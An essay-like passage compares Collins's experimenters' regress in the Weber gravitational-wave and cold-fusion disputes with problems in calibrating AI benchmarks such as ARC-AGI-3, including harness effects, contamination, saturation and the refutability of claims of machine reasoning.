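Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, object that Collins has rediscovered an ancient argument. The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus asked how people could settle a dispute about the standard of truth, since they would need an agreed standard to judge by, then another to justify that one, and so on without end. Godin and Gingras recommend the answer of later, "mitigated" sceptics, who stopped demanding certainty and accepted that people can still reach agreement by arguing well. Zuppone (2018), in *The Experimenters' Regress*, quotes Collins's reply that the earlier versions of the argument date from before controlled experiments were invented.

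The objection doesn't refute Collins, since an old argument can still be a good one, but it does suggest that his argument applies too widely. The sceptic's argument covers thermometers as well as Weber's bars, yet nobody has a decades-long dispute about thermometers. If gravitational waves were a special case in 1970, the circle alone cannot explain why.

A better candidate explanation is that physicists could check little independently. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, argues that calibration need not be circular, because the test signal differs from the one the experimenter is looking for and has already been measured by other means. That measurement depends on assumptions too, but physicists can adopt them provisionally and revise them if later results conflict with them. On this view, a new instrument's credibility comes from older ones. The ordinary physics of vibrating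 metal gave physicists some reason to trust Weber's bars, but there was no earlier observation of a gravitational wave for the bars to reproduce.

Collins is right that no single experiment forced anyone to reject Weber's claims, and that calibration always assumes some likeness between the test and the target. But the assumption was modest here, because an aluminium bar rings at the same pitch whatever sets it going, and the one serious proposal for why a wave might have an extra effect, Weber's idea about stored energy, failed Drever's tests. Franklin's case that the physicists had good reasons seems stronger.

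Collins has the better evidence about how other physicists behaved afterwards. In 1976 Weber and his collaborators published a detailed defence, reporting that the excess persisted over a wide range of thresholds. If true, this would have answered the charge that he had tuned the thresholds. Franklin, who is unsympathetic to Weber's claim, found that nobody tried to rebut the paper, and thinks another physicist would have had to reanalyse Weber's data to check it. A year later Weber described further precautions. He had withdrawn from processing the data in 1972, and his group occasionally fed in artificial signals to show that it could detect them. Other physicists mostly ignored this as well.

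Ignoring Weber may have been reasonable. Almassi (2022) argues in *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* that the dispute was both social and evidential, and that a scientist's credibility can itself be evidence. Weber had reported a matching signal in two sets of data taken four hours apart, which gave others a reason to doubt his next report. The physicists Collins studied mentioned nationality as well as past errors, though nationality is no reason to doubt a report. Collins says that Franklin misreads him and that he never claimed Weber's critics were irrational.

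Collins's *Surviving Closure* describes how work on the rejected gravitational wave claims continued for another quarter of a century, at first with support from the same institutions that funded rival work. Weber lost his main grant in 1987, after Garwin had urged the National Science Foundation to stop funding him, and carried on with money he raised himself. He still believed he had detected the waves when he died in 2000.

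### From secret tests to a detection

Other physicists kept looking for gravitational waves, partly because Weber had shown that one could try. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has sites in Louisiana and Washington State. At each site, laser beams travel along two perpendicular four-kilometre arms and reveal tiny differences between the arms' lengths. With Weber's history in mind, LIGO's physicists wanted to know how they would behave when a signal appeared, so they arranged *blind injections*. A few people had permission to secretly nudge the mirrors the way a real wave would, and everyone else had to analyse the data without knowing whether anyone had done so.

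In September 2007 a possible signal appeared, later called the "Equinox Event", and the team argued over it for about a year and a half before learning that it was an injection (Collins 2011). A stronger signal arrived in September 2010, nicknamed "Big Dog" because it seemed to come from the direction of Canis Major. This time the physicists wrote a complete paper announcing a discovery. In March 2011 their leaders opened a sealed envelope and told them that this signal was also a fake.

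The injections did not answer Collins's point about calibration. Pushing a mirror, like sending an electrical pulse into a bar, only imitates a gravitational wave, and the pattern of the push came from the theory under test. But the injections did test the data analysis, which had gone badly wrong in the 1970s. Analysts who don't know whether a signal is real cannot adjust their thresholds to get the answer they want, and a team that has found a planted signal can estimate how large a signal it would miss.

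On 14 September 2015 both LIGO sites recorded a signal that lasted about a fifth of a second. It reached Louisiana seven milliseconds before Washington State, within the time light needs to travel between them. The team confirmed that nobody had injected it. Its frequency and strength rose together before it died away, as relativity predicts for two black holes spiralling together and merging. To estimate how often noise alone would imitate this, the physicists shifted one site's data in time relative to the other's and counted the coincidences, which came to less than one in 200,000 years. *Gravity's Ghost*, Collins's book on the Equinox Event, points out that this method is close to the one Weber pioneered.

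LIGO announced the detection on 11 February 2016, and almost all physicists accepted it within months. The signal gave them more to check than Weber's had. Weber's bars rang at their own pitch whatever hit them, so his events had no distinctive shape, whereas LIGO's signal matched a detailed prediction from start to finish. The energy it implied was enormous but physically possible. The team also released the data around the event so that outsiders could analyse them.

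Physicists had also become confident in the meantime that gravitational waves existed. From the late 1970s Joseph Taylor and his colleagues had timed a pulsar, a star that emits regular radio pulses, as it orbited a companion. The orbit was shrinking at the rate expected if the pair were losing energy to gravitational waves. Franklin (2017) notes that LIGO claimed the first *direct* detection to distinguish its result from this one. Unlike Weber's contemporaries, physicists in 2016 already had good reason to think they knew part of the answer, so the circle in Collins's argument was much less of a problem for them.

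A 2016 post on Shells and Pebbles, a history of science blog, called the detection a serious blow to the stronger forms of social constructivism, the view that scientific facts owe more to social processes than to nature. A signal with that shape is certainly hard to explain as the product of negotiation. Even so, trust played a large part in its quick acceptance. No other observatory could have seen the wave, and both detectors belonged to the same collaboration, so nobody outside could repeat the observation as six groups had tried to repeat Weber's. An independent check came in August 2017, when LIGO and the Virgo detector in Italy registered the merger of two neutron stars. Less than two seconds after the merger, a satellite detected gamma rays, and telescopes soon found the fading glow in a galaxy 130 million light-years away.

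## Do AI benchmarks face the same problem as Weber's detector?

Researchers who test language models for general intelligence face much the same problem Weber did around 1970. They have no agreed earlier case of general intelligence in a machine, so a new test has no known result to reproduce. When a model scores badly, it may lack the ability, or the test may have failed to bring it out. ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example, because in 2026 OpenAI and the foundation that runs the test publicly disagreed about which of these had happened.

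### How the test works

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until they do, so reflexes don't matter. Henry and colleagues kept letters, numbers and familiar objects out of the games. Players can rely only on knowledge that people acquire in early childhood, such as that solid objects collide. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic rules, which later levels combine. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the foundation holds back 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its annual competition.

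Models score higher when they finish levels in fewer moves. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and a model takes *a* moves, it scores (*h*/*a*)². A model that takes 20 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. A model can earn a little extra by beating the baseline, but not enough to make up for unfinished levels. The final score is the average over all the games. A total of 7.8% could therefore come from finishing many levels slowly or a few of them well, so it isn't the percentage of games solved.

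The baseline comes from 486 members of the public who played at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so those who got stuck don't affect the baseline.

### A puzzling 7.8%

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The foundation attributed the low scores to the models. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it reviewed 160 recordings of games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. They mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger, and sometimes they finished a level by luck and carried a wrong theory of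 the game into the next.

In July OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A commentator in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure "scandalous", given how good such models had become at mathematics. OpenAI was surprised for the same reason, but began to suspect the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed.

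OpenAI traced much of the trouble to the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can see, remember and use. The foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI then turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, *compaction*, summarised the older material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

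Both runs used the same model, so much of the low score must have come from the harness. But OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result and had used only the public games, which Henry and colleagues consider too easy and too exposed to measure progress.

The foundation then made the comparison itself, on games that it keeps hidden. It ran GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness and with a "provider adapter", which switches on OpenAI's own features for retaining reasoning and compacting the history. It also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through before it replies. ARC Prize published all twelve scores:

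| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra did far better than at maximum effort without it. Continuity from one move to the next seems to have mattered much more than long deliberation before each move. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

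A company with twelve scores to choose from can report the most flattering one, much as Levine showed that Weber could have done with his thresholds. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6% and the published one 99.99%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. The choice among the six adapter runs hardly matters, since they all scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. It is a more serious mistake to compare Astra's 99.9% from an adapter run with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness, as TNW admits it also did. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain in two months.

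Later models show the same gap between harnesses. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. But *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% and Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. So the harness affects both which company ranks first and how close the models' scores are to people's.

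### Which harness gives the true score?

The foundation originally had a good argument for a bare harness. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on other games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Henry and colleagues concluded that such a score partly measures the ingenuity of the people who built the harness. They also took the 97.1% to show that the test's interface was not holding the models back, but that is hard to maintain after OpenAI's experiment.

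The foundation now reports both scores and gives a reason for each. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions, using whatever notes it chooses to carry forward. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it.

Collins's circle appears here. Someone who thinks language models lack general intelligence can treat 62.7% as the true reading and attribute the rest to OpenAI's software, while someone who thinks Astra is AGI can reply that the standard harness severely limited its performance. In July the commentator and OpenAI saw the same 7.8% result and had similarly high opinions of the model's mathematics, but they disagreed about whether the model or the test had failed.

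The dispute soon escaped this circle, because the foundation's game logs and testing code were public and OpenAI could find the two settings and change them. The foundation repeated the comparison on hidden games, and both sides now accept both numbers. This is Franklin's strategy of interfering with something and checking that the reading changes as it should. Weber's critics had a harder task, because nobody could switch a gravitational wave on and off.

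They can still disagree about how much of the surrounding software to count as part of the model. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers remembered the game from one move to the next and didn't have to reconstruct it from brief notes each time. Unlike the Duke harness, the adapter contains no strategy for playing these games. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it is the same for all of them.

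More elaborate software makes the boundary harder to draw. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system around a freely available Chinese model that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The model tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves, then writes confirmed rules and rejected guesses into files it can consult later. Frieder credits the result to many complementary design and training choices. Whether the model or the whole system produced the score matters a great deal to the claim that language models are already AGI. It matters less to the claim that they are progress toward AGI, since a language model could be an essential part of a general system.

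### What could calibrate a test of general intelligence?

Researchers need a known case of general intelligence to calibrate such a test, and people are the natural choice. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls them "our only proof point of general intelligence". A test that people failed would be a bad one. But the fact that people pass ARC-AGI-3 is not very informative, because the designers tried 414 candidate games and sent back those that too few people could finish.

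Individual people also do worse than the phrase "humans can solve 100%" suggests. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that in an earlier study, 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64% on one set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark. Nobody concludes that the people with low scores lack general intelligence. The usual explanations are that they were tired, careless or confused by the format, and the foundation itself left out testers who rushed through the games. Researchers already know that people are intelligent, so they blame a low score on the test or the conditions. They don't know whether a model is intelligent, and they have no agreed rule for when to excuse its low score in the same way.

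A calibration also needs negative cases, systems that everyone agrees are not generally intelligent. The designers checked one kind by accepting a level only if a player making random moves would win it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Small specialised programs are a harder case, and some have done surprisingly well. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 7 million adjustable settings, tiny by the standards of language models, that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Another, with only 76,000 settings and no training before being given each puzzle, scored 20%. In a preview contest for ARC-AGI-3, a small network that learned to predict which moves would change the screen won with 12.58%. No leading language model reached 1% at the full launch, although the games were different.

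None of these programs could hold a conversation, so a moderate score on an ARC test is not by itself a sign of general intelligence. Its significance depends largely on how the system achieved it. The foundation accepts this and tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official list. A sceptic like Maudlin could fairly point out that interpreting the score then requires knowing how the machine works and what its developers trained it on.

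Another way to check ARC-AGI-3 is to compare it with other tests. If it measured general ability, a jump from 7.8% to 62.7% should come with large gains elsewhere. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, the same as the model it replaced. Astra improved at long office-type tasks and gave far fewer false answers on a test of knowledge, but it got worse at a set of economically important tasks and at some scientific programming. Its new mathematics shows that it can do more than win puzzle games, but the mixed results on other tests suggest that ARC-AGI-3 measures something narrower than AGI, which the foundation defines as covering any skill a human can acquire.

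Even if a benchmark were perfectly calibrated on people, people would be an imperfect substitute for models, just as an electrical pulse was for a gravitational wave. A person sees each game as a picture, while a model receives it as text. More importantly, Mitchell's point about uneven skills applies. Someone who works out a strange game in eight minutes can probably also learn to use a new office system, but a model that wins the game may not be able to.

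### Answers in the training data

Many tests and their answers are freely available online, so they can end up in a model's training text, which researchers call *contamination*. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to anatomy. They used six older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

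They began by searching the web for 513 of the questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five results along with the correct answer. By this measure, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated, including six of the nine in philosophy. This shows that the answers were easy to find, but not that any model had learned them. They also estimated that contamination added about four percentage points to scores, but they didn't measure this effect. They calculated it by multiplying together the accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4.

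In a second experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 other questions to refer indirectly to what they were about. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. The drop could mean that the models had memorised the original wording, but indirect questions may also be harder, and nobody gave both versions to people to find out. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, was the only model that did slightly better on them. The paper's breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points, which doesn't match the overall drop of 7.0.

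Reddy and Karmakar then went back to the 513 questions, hid either one wrong answer or one word of the question, and asked the models to supply what was missing. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised. Random guessing, which they expected to give a near-zero rate, is the wrong comparison for this figure because language models are good at filling blanks, even in sentences they have never seen. The models reproduced a hidden wrong answer word for word 14.2% of the time, which is much harder to explain unless they had seen the question.

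DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and it never reproduced a hidden word or answer exactly. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as an unusual kind of memorisation. A fault in how their software collected the model's answers seems likelier, since R1 was among the stronger models of its time. Such a fault would make the study's own scores for R1 unreliable.

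So contamination is probably common, though its size is uncertain. It is a reason to distrust small score differences on old public exams, but it can't explain Astra's new bound on prime gaps.

Keeping the questions secret helps, but a model can still train on questions very like them. A model receives the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as grids of numbers, which the public version displays as colours. Chollet and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colours, "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colour code. They infer that its training included plenty of ARC data. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful ones. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether any company had done this on purpose, or how much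 it had raised scores.

The foundation therefore designed ARC-AGI-3's hidden games to be unlike the public ones. This makes Astra's result harder to attribute to practice on similar games, but the score alone can't rule out such practice, and outsiders can't inspect all of OpenAI's training data.

### Tests that wear out

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems from 2019 until late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 made a breakthrough on it. The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. A month later, a version of o3 scored about 3% on it, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, while people averaged 60%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%. About half a year after ARC-AGI-3 was released, Astra came close to a perfect score on it with the adapter.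 Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing something new.

The foundation had explained its method in advance, though to someone who thinks AGI has arrived, the result looks like a test that changes whenever a machine passes it. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will be here when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. On that view, each new version is a search for a counterexample to the claim that AGI has arrived, and a version has served its purpose once AI saturates it.

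The method limits what a low first score can show. The designers look for formats that are hard for machines and keep only games that people can finish, so they are partly responsible for a wide gap at launch. The gap shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are among the things people do. A designer could search just as hard for tasks that are easy for models and hard for people. Chollet's criterion is also hard to satisfy conclusively, because a failure to find a counterexample might only mean that nobody has looked in the right place.

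The shrinking lifespans, from five years to less than a year and a half and then to six months, are more informative than any single score. One would expect this pattern if tasks of this kind were becoming scarce, but also if companies had begun training for each new version as soon as it appeared. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to test models on new kinds of task that no company had heard about before finishing its training.

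### Is there one general ability behind the scores?

Psychologists have a precise, if limited, sense of "general" intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single factor, *g*, explains the pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer looked for the same pattern in language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025, but scores exist for only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs.

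Krakauer first calculated how strongly the benchmarks correlate with each other. For the eight with enough data, all 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the one weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. Its share of the total is

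share = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ),

where *k* is the number of benchmarks, each λ measures how much variation one combination captures, and λ₁ is the largest. With five benchmarks and the 19 models that had scores on all of them, λ₁ was 4.50 out of a total of about 5, a share of 90%. In people, a single factor usually accounts for 40 to 60%.

Much of this pattern could come from the passage of time, though it looks like strong evidence of a general ability. Later models tend to do better than early ones on every kind of test. If researchers tested children of all ages together, arithmetic and vocabulary scores would correlate for the same reason, even if the two were barely related among ten-year-olds. Models also share much of their training text, and companies work to improve their scores on known benchmarks, so neither the models nor the tests are as independent as psychologists would want.

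Krakauer therefore split the models by period and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks. The share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. Krakauer suggests that two abilities were separating, one for long chains of reasoning and the other for breadth of recall. If so, the models were becoming less like a single general intelligence in Spearman's sense while becoming much more capable.

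The last figure is based on only four models, as the paper acknowledges. With so few, the share cannot fall below a third even if the scores are unrelated, and one unusual model can change it greatly. The figures for the two earlier periods, based on eight and seven models, are somewhat firmer. They suggest that abilities were correlated among models of roughly the same age, which gives Chen and colleagues a partial answer to Mitchell's point that one skill doesn't predict another in AI systems. A larger study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, covered 591 models and found that one factor explained about 66% of the variance in scores. They preferred to call it general *achievement* because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than an ability to handle new problems.

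A strong general factor would still not show that any model is generally intelligent. The analysis uses only differences between models, so a task that every model fails drops out, as does a benchmark on which every model is nearly perfect. The analysis can therefore find that the models' measured abilities rise together and still miss an ability that all of them lack.

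## Why did cold fusion close so fast, and can claims about AI be checked in the same way?

The argument over Weber's bars took about six years to die down, while the one over cold fusion took a few months. The science writer George Musser recalls in Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) that he was on a six-month backpacking trip in 1989, and the dispute was over by the time he caught up with the news. The cold fusion claim was at least as surprising as Weber's, but hundreds of scientists were able to test it.

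### The missing neutrons

Atomic nuclei repel each other, so fusing them normally takes temperatures of millions of degrees. On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and his British collaborator Martin Fleischmann, announced at a press conference that they had done it in a jar on a table. The jar held heavy water, which contains deuterium (hydrogen with an extra neutron) in place of ordinary hydrogen. They passed a current through it between a platinum electrode and a palladium one. Palladium absorbs hydrogen, and they thought the current would pack deuterium into the metal tightly enough for nuclei to fuse. The cell usually stayed at about 30 °C, but in some runs it suddenly warmed to about 50 °C with no change in the power supplied, and stayed there for two days or more. Fleischmann and Pons concluded that a chemical reaction could not have produced that much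 energy.

They had to calculate the excess, because a cell loses energy in more than one way. The current splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, and in an open cell these gases carry energy away as they escape. For a cell with voltage *V* and current *I*,

excess heat = heat out − (*V* − 1.527 volts) × *I*,

where 1.527 volts × *I* is the power that goes into splitting the water. If some of the gas recombines inside the cell, it gives this energy back, and the formula counts it as excess. Greco (2021), in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, points out that most of the positive results came from open cells, and that the reported excess was much smaller than 1.527 × *I*. A modest amount of recombination could therefore have produced it.

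Fusion should also leave traces far easier to detect than heat. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, about half the time they produce a neutron and a light form of helium, and about half the time a proton and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. About once in ten million times, they produce ordinary helium and a gamma ray. One watt of fusion heat should therefore come with roughly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill the experimenters. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 4,000 a second. In *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a panel of the US Department of Energy's Energy Research Advisory Board calculated that this was a billion times too few for the heat they claimed.

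Palladium was also an unlikely place for fusion. Greco gives the smallest distance between deuterium atoms in the metal as 0.17 nanometres, more than twice the distance in a molecule of deuterium gas. Even at the closer spacing in the gas, a mass of deuterium equal to the Sun's would produce only about one fusion a year.

### Eight months of checking

Scientists around the world started repeating the experiment within hours, and the panel estimated that this work cost tens of millions of dollars in the United States alone. Some early results were positive. On 10 April a group at Texas A&M University reported excess heat and another at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported neutrons. Three days later the Georgia group withdrew its result after finding that its neutron detector gave false readings when it got warm. The Texas group later found bad wiring in its thermometers.

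Fleischmann and Pons had published a gamma-ray measurement as evidence of neutrons, since water that absorbs neutrons gives off gamma rays of a known energy. These rays produce a sharp peak in a detector's readings, along with a broad shelf at lower energies from rays that deposit only part of their energy. The shelf ends abruptly at a point called the Compton edge. Physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) noticed that the published peak had no Compton edge, so those gamma rays could not have caused it. Fleischmann and Pons disputed this, but their much longer paper the following year contained no nuclear measurements.

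Nathan Lewis's group at Caltech tried many variations of the experiment and found no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium, as Science Frontiers noted at the time. Lewis also worked out that the Utah chemists had estimated the excess heat in their first paper from measurements that showed none. MIT's cells produced no excess heat either. On 1 May, less than six weeks after the press conference, the American Physical Society held a session on cold fusion in Baltimore. Eight of the nine leading speakers said they considered the claim dead, and the ninth abstained.

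The national laboratories ran longer tests. In a June summary for the Department of Energy (1989), Sandia National Laboratories reported running Utah-type cells for up to 45 days without heat, tritium or neutrons. Its detectors registered some neutrons and neutron bursts that turned out to be false, which suggested how other groups might have fooled themselves. The panel had drafted its conclusions by July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research*, and published them in November. Its members included Richard Garwin, who had done much to discredit Weber's results. The panel found no convincing evidence of a new energy source or a nuclear process. It recommended against special funding but supported modest, well-designed experiments. By Greco's count, 13 of the 18 heat experiments had found no excess heat.

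### "You loaded it wrongly"

Believers replied that the failed experiments had used the wrong palladium, the wrong batch of heavy water, too small a current or too little time. Their most specific explanation concerned *loading*, the number of deuterium atoms per palladium atom. Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* reports that Michael McKubre and his colleagues at the research institute SRI International ran many experiments in the 1990s and saw excess heat only above a certain loading. Believers put this threshold at 0.875, whereas palladium normally takes up about 0.7 hydrogen atoms per palladium atom. Most groups that failed in 1989 and 1990 never reported their loading.

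This resembles the experimenters' regress, since the main sign that someone had prepared a cell properly was that it produced heat. The panel acknowledged that believers could discount any good negative experiment as "merely not working for unknown reasons", and it did not claim to have disproved every report. A numerical loading threshold improves on "unknown reasons" because an experimenter can measure the loading without knowing whether the cell makes heat. Researchers at Sandia had already forced deuterium into palladium by other methods, reaching loadings of 0.9 and 1.6, and detected no charged particles. But someone who believed in a new process that released only heat could dismiss those tests too.

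In 2004 the Department of Energy asked 18 scientists to review the best evidence believers could present. Its *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) describes a surprisingly even split over whether the cells produced excess power. Of the reviewers who addressed the evidence for nuclear reactions, two-thirds did not find it conclusive and only one found it convincing. Believers now argued that deuterium in palladium fuses into ordinary helium and passes its energy to the metal as heat, without emitting a gamma ray. They had detected helium in five of sixteen cells that reportedly produced heat, but at levels so low that it could have come from the air. Most reviewers, including some who accepted the evidence for excess heat, complained that nobody could repeat the effect reliably and that it hadn't grown in over a decade.

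From 2015, Google spent $10 million on another search for cold fusion by a team of about 30. Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, write that they wanted to find out whether scientists had rejected the subject too early. According to Physics World's *'Cold case' of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), they heated 420 samples of nickel powder, which some researchers in Italy had claimed would give off excess energy in hydrogen gas, and found none. They repeated a Los Alamos experiment for weeks at a time without producing extra tritium. In several dozen attempts to load palladium, they passed a loading ratio of 0.875 only twice. They found no evidence of cold fusion, but with so few highly loaded samples they had barely tested the condition believers considered most important.

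Curtis Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia has since used a bench-top accelerator to fire deuterium at a palladium target, as the university's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes. Packing more deuterium into the target with an electric current raised the fusion rate by 15% on average, but the device yielded about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input, according to Nature Asia. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) describes it as unlikely to become a source of energy. The accelerator supplies the energy that brings the nuclei together, so the result doesn't support Fleischmann and Pons. Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, more modestly credits the team with having been right that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying. Feldman (2026), in *Nuclear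 fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*, reports newer evidence that a metal's environment affects how deuterium fuses, but none of this work has produced a cell that heats itself.

A small group of researchers still works on cold fusion. The field has held international conferences since 1990, and a newspaper estimated in 2004 that it had 100 to 200 members. The sociologist Bart Simon called this "undead science" in his 2002 book of that name, meaning research that continues after most scientists have declared the question dead. Isolation from other scientists probably made the work worse. In 1994 the Caltech physicist David Goodstein observed that outsiders no longer criticised cold fusion papers, and that insiders held back their own criticism for fear of helping their enemies.

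The philosopher Huw Price thinks scientists have been too dismissive of cold fusion, and too dismissive of that criticism as well. He told Musser that a journal had just rejected a paper he had co-written about it. He may well be right about scientists' attitude, but the 1989 verdict has held up, even though people who hoped to overturn it had decades and a lot of money. Utah put $4.5 million into a cold fusion institute, which found no excess heat before its funds ran out in 1991. Japan ended a $20 million programme in 1997.

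### Why it ended in months

Many laboratories could afford to test cold fusion. Measuring small amounts of heat is difficult, but the cell was a pair of electrodes, a battery and a jar. Because so many groups tried it at once with different instruments, believers could not blame the failures on one hostile group or one bad detector.

According to nuclear theory, a cell producing a watt of fusion should also emit a flood of particles, such as neutrons, so critics could look for those. Weber's opponents had no comparable test and could only argue about whether his pulses were real. This is largely how physicists avoided Collins's circle. They had calibrated neutron detectors on other sources, so they knew the detectors worked without having to know whether cold fusion existed. Believers could explain the missing particles only by proposing a new nuclear process, and each feature they added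 to it (no neutrons, no gamma rays) made it less like any known reaction.

The Utah chemists also lost people's trust. They had gone to the press before other scientists could read a paper, and the institute in Utah later withheld evidence to protect its patents. In 1990 Michael Salamon, a physicist at Pons's university, published negative results with nine colleagues, and a lawyer for Pons and Fleischmann threatened to sue Salamon's group unless it retracted the paper. The lawyer apologised, but after all this the Utah chemists could not expect other scientists to accept an unexplained success on trust.

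In McMullin's terms, physicists resolved the question of fusion but largely abandoned the question of heat. Half the reviewers in 2004 still thought the heat might be real. Once people no longer believed it was nuclear, an unexplained discrepancy of a few per cent in a difficult measurement was not worth most chemists' time.

### What carries over to AI?

Testing a released language model is even easier than building a cold fusion cell, since it takes only an internet connection. But almost nobody can train one, and some of the most impressive results come from models that companies have not released. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes repeating a result from repeating the conclusion drawn from it. Repeating a result should be easy in AI because researchers can copy code and data, although small differences in implementation sometimes change the numbers.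 Repeating a conclusion is harder, because a finding that one method beats another often fails when somebody changes the experimental settings. Many laboratories could get the same score from the same model and still be wrong about what it means.

AI also has no equivalent of the missing neutrons. Physicists could calculate how many neutrons a watt of fusion must produce, but no accepted theory specifies what else a machine must be able to do if it is generally intelligent. Sceptics' claims can't be tested either unless they specify which capacity the models lack. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object to people who dismiss language models as "just" next-word predictors without specifying one.

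### Are claims of machine reasoning refutable?

Elchanan Mossel, a mathematician at MIT, argues that claims about machine reasoning fail a more basic requirement. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a statement is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, contends that reports of language models making discoveries do not meet this standard, for four reasons:

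1. Nobody outside the company can search the training data, so a "discovery" may have been there all along, perhaps in another language or in different notation.
2. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment.
3. Reports usually omit the transcript of prompts and answers, so readers can't tell how much the human contributed.
4. Researchers seldom report failed attempts, or what the same people could have done without AI.

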